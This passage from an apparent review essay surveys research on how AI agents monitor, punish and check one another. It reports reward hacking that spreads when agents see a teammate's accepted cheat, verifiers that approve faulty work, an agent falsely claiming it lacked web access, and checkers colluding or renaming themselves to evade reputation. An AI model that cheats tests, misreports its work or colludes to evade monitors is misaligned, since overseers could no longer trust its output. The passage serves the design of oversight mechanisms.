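If these results carried over to real systems, there would be plenty of outsiders willing to punish. But critics of the human experiments objected that the observer had little to do except punish, and the same objection applies here. Ten points in a prompt are also worth nothing to a model, so giving up points to punish is no real sacrifice. The wording matters a good deal too. Asking participants to rate their emotions before deciding made them punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. If one extra question can raise a model's willingness to punish, an owner's instructions can probably lower it, and an owner who pays for the computing has a reason to do so.

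### Groups that can punish their own members

In public goods games, the players have a stake in one another's conduct. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven AI agents play 15 rounds of one such game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens of play money and joined one of two groups. Members of either group could pay into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Members of one group also had another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments, which cost one token each. A reward gave the recipient one token, and a punishment took away three.

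The human figures come from a 2006 experiment with the same basic design.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
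| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They generally contributed less, and o1-mini wrote in one round that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

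GPT-4o agents nearly always chose the group with sanctions but hardly ever punished anyone, and none of them free-rode. Their groups seem to have cooperated without needing enforcement. They might have done badly against a determined free-rider, but the experiment couldn't test this because all the agents in each group ran the same model.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether punishment changes how much agents contribute to a shared pool. Four agents played ten rounds, using one of six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each player. In one version, players could also spend one token to take three from another player. This option lowered the agents' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size, whereas among people it raises them from about 3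 tokens to 15.

A "level-k" player reasons a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do. Teo argues that these models settle on a level based on the type of game and don't revise it between rounds. An agent like that won't learn from being fined. Punishment also had less to correct, because the models' contributions mostly didn't fall, while people's fall by about 0.9 tokens a round without punishment.

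The agents also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, the players who contributed most received the most punishment, although with the largest model, those who contributed least did. Teo treats this result as tentative because it changed with the wording of the prompt. The program that read the agents' answers recorded any it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

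The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured whether a model would punish, and Teo measured whether punishment made others behave better. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also offered rewards as an option, and most models preferred them to punishment. The studies also used different models, all of them old by late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. But agents that readily punish others will deter nobody if the punished agents don't change their behavior. Suspending an agent's access or charging its owner avoids this problem because it doesn't require the agent to learn anything.

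### Verifiers that approve faulty work

Players in these games could see who had misbehaved, but in real work an agent has to find out. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of three agents tasks such as repairing software. A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work, and a verifier checked the result against the requirements and approved or rejected it. Each agent ran in a separate container so that none could do another's job unnoticed. An automatic grader then determined whether the work was correct.

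When verifiers gave a verdict on work that the grader failed, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. In 942 cases the verifier gave no verdict, and counting those as not approved lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. Verifiers rejected correct work less than 19% of the time.

If 60% of submissions were faulty, between 43% and 48% of the work a verifier approved would be faulty at these error rates. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a verifier.

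Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's statement that it had finished. Some tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it, though separate containers made this much rarer. The first two failures resemble those of a human auditor on a flat fee. But no one had offered the verifiers anything for skipping the work, so better pay isn't an obvious remedy. The verifiers were small, cheap models. An owner that wants to spend little on checking is likely to choose such models, so the result is relevant even if the best models are more careful.

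### Naming one agent to be responsible

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss.

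Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap doesn't always grow with capability.

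Social psychologists use the term *diffusion of responsibility* for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts for signs of this. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but explained the news results less well.

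Free-riding in the usual sense can't be the cause, because all the agents had the same owner and goal. Each programmer had a defined part of the job and mostly kept to it. Owners often want this, since an agent that acts outside its instructions can also do damage.

Mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably close it either, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The volunteer's dilemma has the same solution. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their setup had a project manager who could appoint the lead, which a thousand agents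 with different owners do not have.

### Checking an agent that works for somebody else

Agents with different owners have more reason to check each other, because a false statement may be a tactic rather than a mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with documents and tools that the others couldn't see. The tasks included legal work, security incidents, purchases and contract negotiations, and the models included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

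Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one run, an agent wrote that four outlets agreed on a fact, though it had opened none of them and was relying on text another agent had sent. In another, an agent that could have fetched web pages wrongly reported that it had no access, and the others stopped trying.

Some agents noticed a problem and did nothing useful about it. A shopping agent saw that a seller's claim to be out of stock contradicted the warehouse record, but gave up on the purchase anyway. In a software release, one agent marked a package as malicious and another shipped it, because the first agent's warning could not block the release. Checks happened only where the system forced them, for example by automatically comparing two sets of results and stopping if they differed.

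Automated tools did much of the sorting of these runs, so they may have missed an exception. The finding also doesn't mean that models can't check. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designed a game in which four agents each hold one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, and it dies in the game if it offers a wrong password. With no history to go on, the six models tested made between about two and six checks per game. The rules listed checking as a move, and each check protected the agent that paid for it, whereas nothing prompted agents to check in the work between organisations.

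### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it spreading

Catching a violation may not help much if other agents can see how it worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

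In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of those cheats as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too.

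Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. First, an "accepted" label may act as permission. Agents copied the same cheat much more often with that label than without it, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Second, the record shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Marking the cheat as rejected removes the permission, but agents can still see the code that would pass.

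If that is right, a reviewer should move rejected cheats to a place where people can inspect them but other agents can't. Warnings also reduced cheating. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did so when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat and 2 after a second warning. But 82% still cheated if the warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record. Somebody also has to write the warning, which is itself a small public good, and in these experiments Vaid arranged for it to appear.

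The choice of model can matter more than the reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every setting or version, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Paying for checks with the right to use the system

A marketplace could pay agents to check one another, but fines are an unreliable way to fund this because an offender can leave and return under another name. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) propose paying in tokens that agents need in order to use the system. Their example is a website where agents post content.

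1. An agent that wants to post pays one token, which goes to another agent chosen at random.
2. Agents with fewer than a certain number of tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the checker finds nothing wrong, the post appears and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post. A randomly chosen agent that can afford it pays the checker 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the rules.

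If 5% of posts break the rules, finding a violation earns 20 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of one post. Users collectively bear the cost through a kind of lottery, and the website pays nothing.

If there are too few tokens, agents often don't have enough to post, and if there are too many, all the agents feel they have enough to stop volunteering and monitoring collapses. Nobody checking anything is also an equilibrium, so the website has to announce that agents are expected to volunteer. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed stable.

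When violations are accidental, this scheme can eliminate them. Every post gets a check, and Alechina and colleagues assume that a check always finds a violation if there is one. The checks are worth their cost if

C > (b + α)/b

where C is the harm from a violation and α is the cost of a check, both measured against the value of one post to the agent that posts it. If b is 5% and a check costs a tenth of what a post is worth, a violation has to do at least three times as much harm as a post does good.

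Deliberate violations can't disappear entirely, because checkers are paid per violation and would stop checking if there were none to find. Alechina and colleagues therefore aim to keep violations rare. Their system checks only some posts, chosen after the agent has posted. Suppose a forbidden post is worth κ times as much to its author as a permitted one. If the system checks a fraction 1 − 1/κ of posts, the author gains nothing on average by breaking the rule. For example, if κ is 2, the system checks half of the posts.

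The system then sets an acceptable rate of violations, say 1%, and pays 100 tokens for each one found. If the actual rate rises to 2%, it checks 75% of posts instead of 50%, and violations become unprofitable. If the rate drops below 1%, it checks less and violations rise again. The website needs some agents to break its rules so that the checkers have something to find. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for break-ins at hospitals. Planting harmless fakes, as in Rahman's scheme, would avoid the need for real violations.

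False reports would ruin the scheme if checkers could get away with them, because a checker would collect 20 tokens for calling a clean post a violation, while honest checking earns one on average. Alechina and colleagues assume that checkers can't get away with it. In their system, each post carries its author's digital signature, and a checker has to supply evidence that others can confirm almost instantly. That is realistic for a copied image or a program that deletes files, but much less so for a message that might be an attempt to manipulate another agent. Such cases would need an appeal and a deposit that the checker loses if its report is false. If an appeal exposed half of all false reports, the deposit would have to exceed 20 tokens.

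Checkers can also fail to report what they find. Alechina and colleagues point out that a group of agents could volunteer often and approve one another's forbidden posts. If 10 of 1,000 equally keen volunteers conspired, they would check only about 1% of their group's posts. But if one owner ran 500 of the 1,000 agents, those agents would check half of the owner's posts.

### Agents that can be copied or renamed

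Reputation works among humans partly because people can't easily change their identity. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that reputation is weaker among agents because an owner can copy, replace or rename them. If a new reputation is cheap, the owner has little reason to protect the old one. Suppose an agent's record brings its owner $50,000 of business, but a fresh account could build an equally good record for $1,000. Exposure would then cost the owner only $1,000, so the threat of it wouldn't deter misconduct that gains more than that.

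Chen's experiment suggests that AI agents can quickly build a good record with one another. When a teammate was reliable in game after game, four of the six models cut their checks by between 60% and 85%. Trust recovered more slowly after a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.3 checks per game with a teammate that was always right and 2.1 with one that had failed only in the first game. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.6 and 2.8. A teammate that had failed could therefore do better by returning under a new identity and behaving well than by trying to rebuild trust under its old one.

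The models also differed in which teammates they scrutinized. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed most of their extra scrutiny at the teammate that had failed, while the two larger Claude models rechecked everyone. Rechecking everyone takes more work, but it would be harder for an agent to evade by changing its name.

One defence, used in the token scheme, is to make new agents earn their tokens. They start with none, so an agent can't post, misbehave, and return with a fresh supply. But posting fees go to agents at random, so an owner with half the accounts would collect roughly half the fees without checking anything. Starting with no tokens also makes it harder for honest newcomers to take part.

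Copying also has benefits for reputation. If 10,000 agents run the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one is evidence about the rest, so a tester can learn about all of them much faster than about 10,000 people. But the owner can change the instructions or tools overnight, and the old evidence may no longer apply.

For these reasons Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for the agents they run, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used. An owner who discarded an agent with a bad record would still carry that record. This places the incentive on the owner, who decides how much computing an agent may use for checking. Somebody would have to verify who the owners are, because otherwise a dishonest owner could change its own name as easily as it changes the names of its agents.

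Törnberg applies the idea to scientific publishing by AI agents. Owners would earn credits when their agents wrote adequate reviews of others' papers, and spend them to submit their own. Unlike Alechina and colleagues' checkers, a reviewer could earn credit for a review that found nothing wrong. That removes the need for a steady supply of violations, but it brings back the problem of the flat fee. Törnberg expects some owners to earn credits with superficial reviews or to trade favours, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

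Törnberg also wants reviewers to come from different owners and, where possible, different model families, and to record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Five copies of one model are likely to miss the same fault, so their agreement adds little to a single copy's opinion. He has built a journal called MoltJournal to try out these rules, but his paper describes its design and gives no results.
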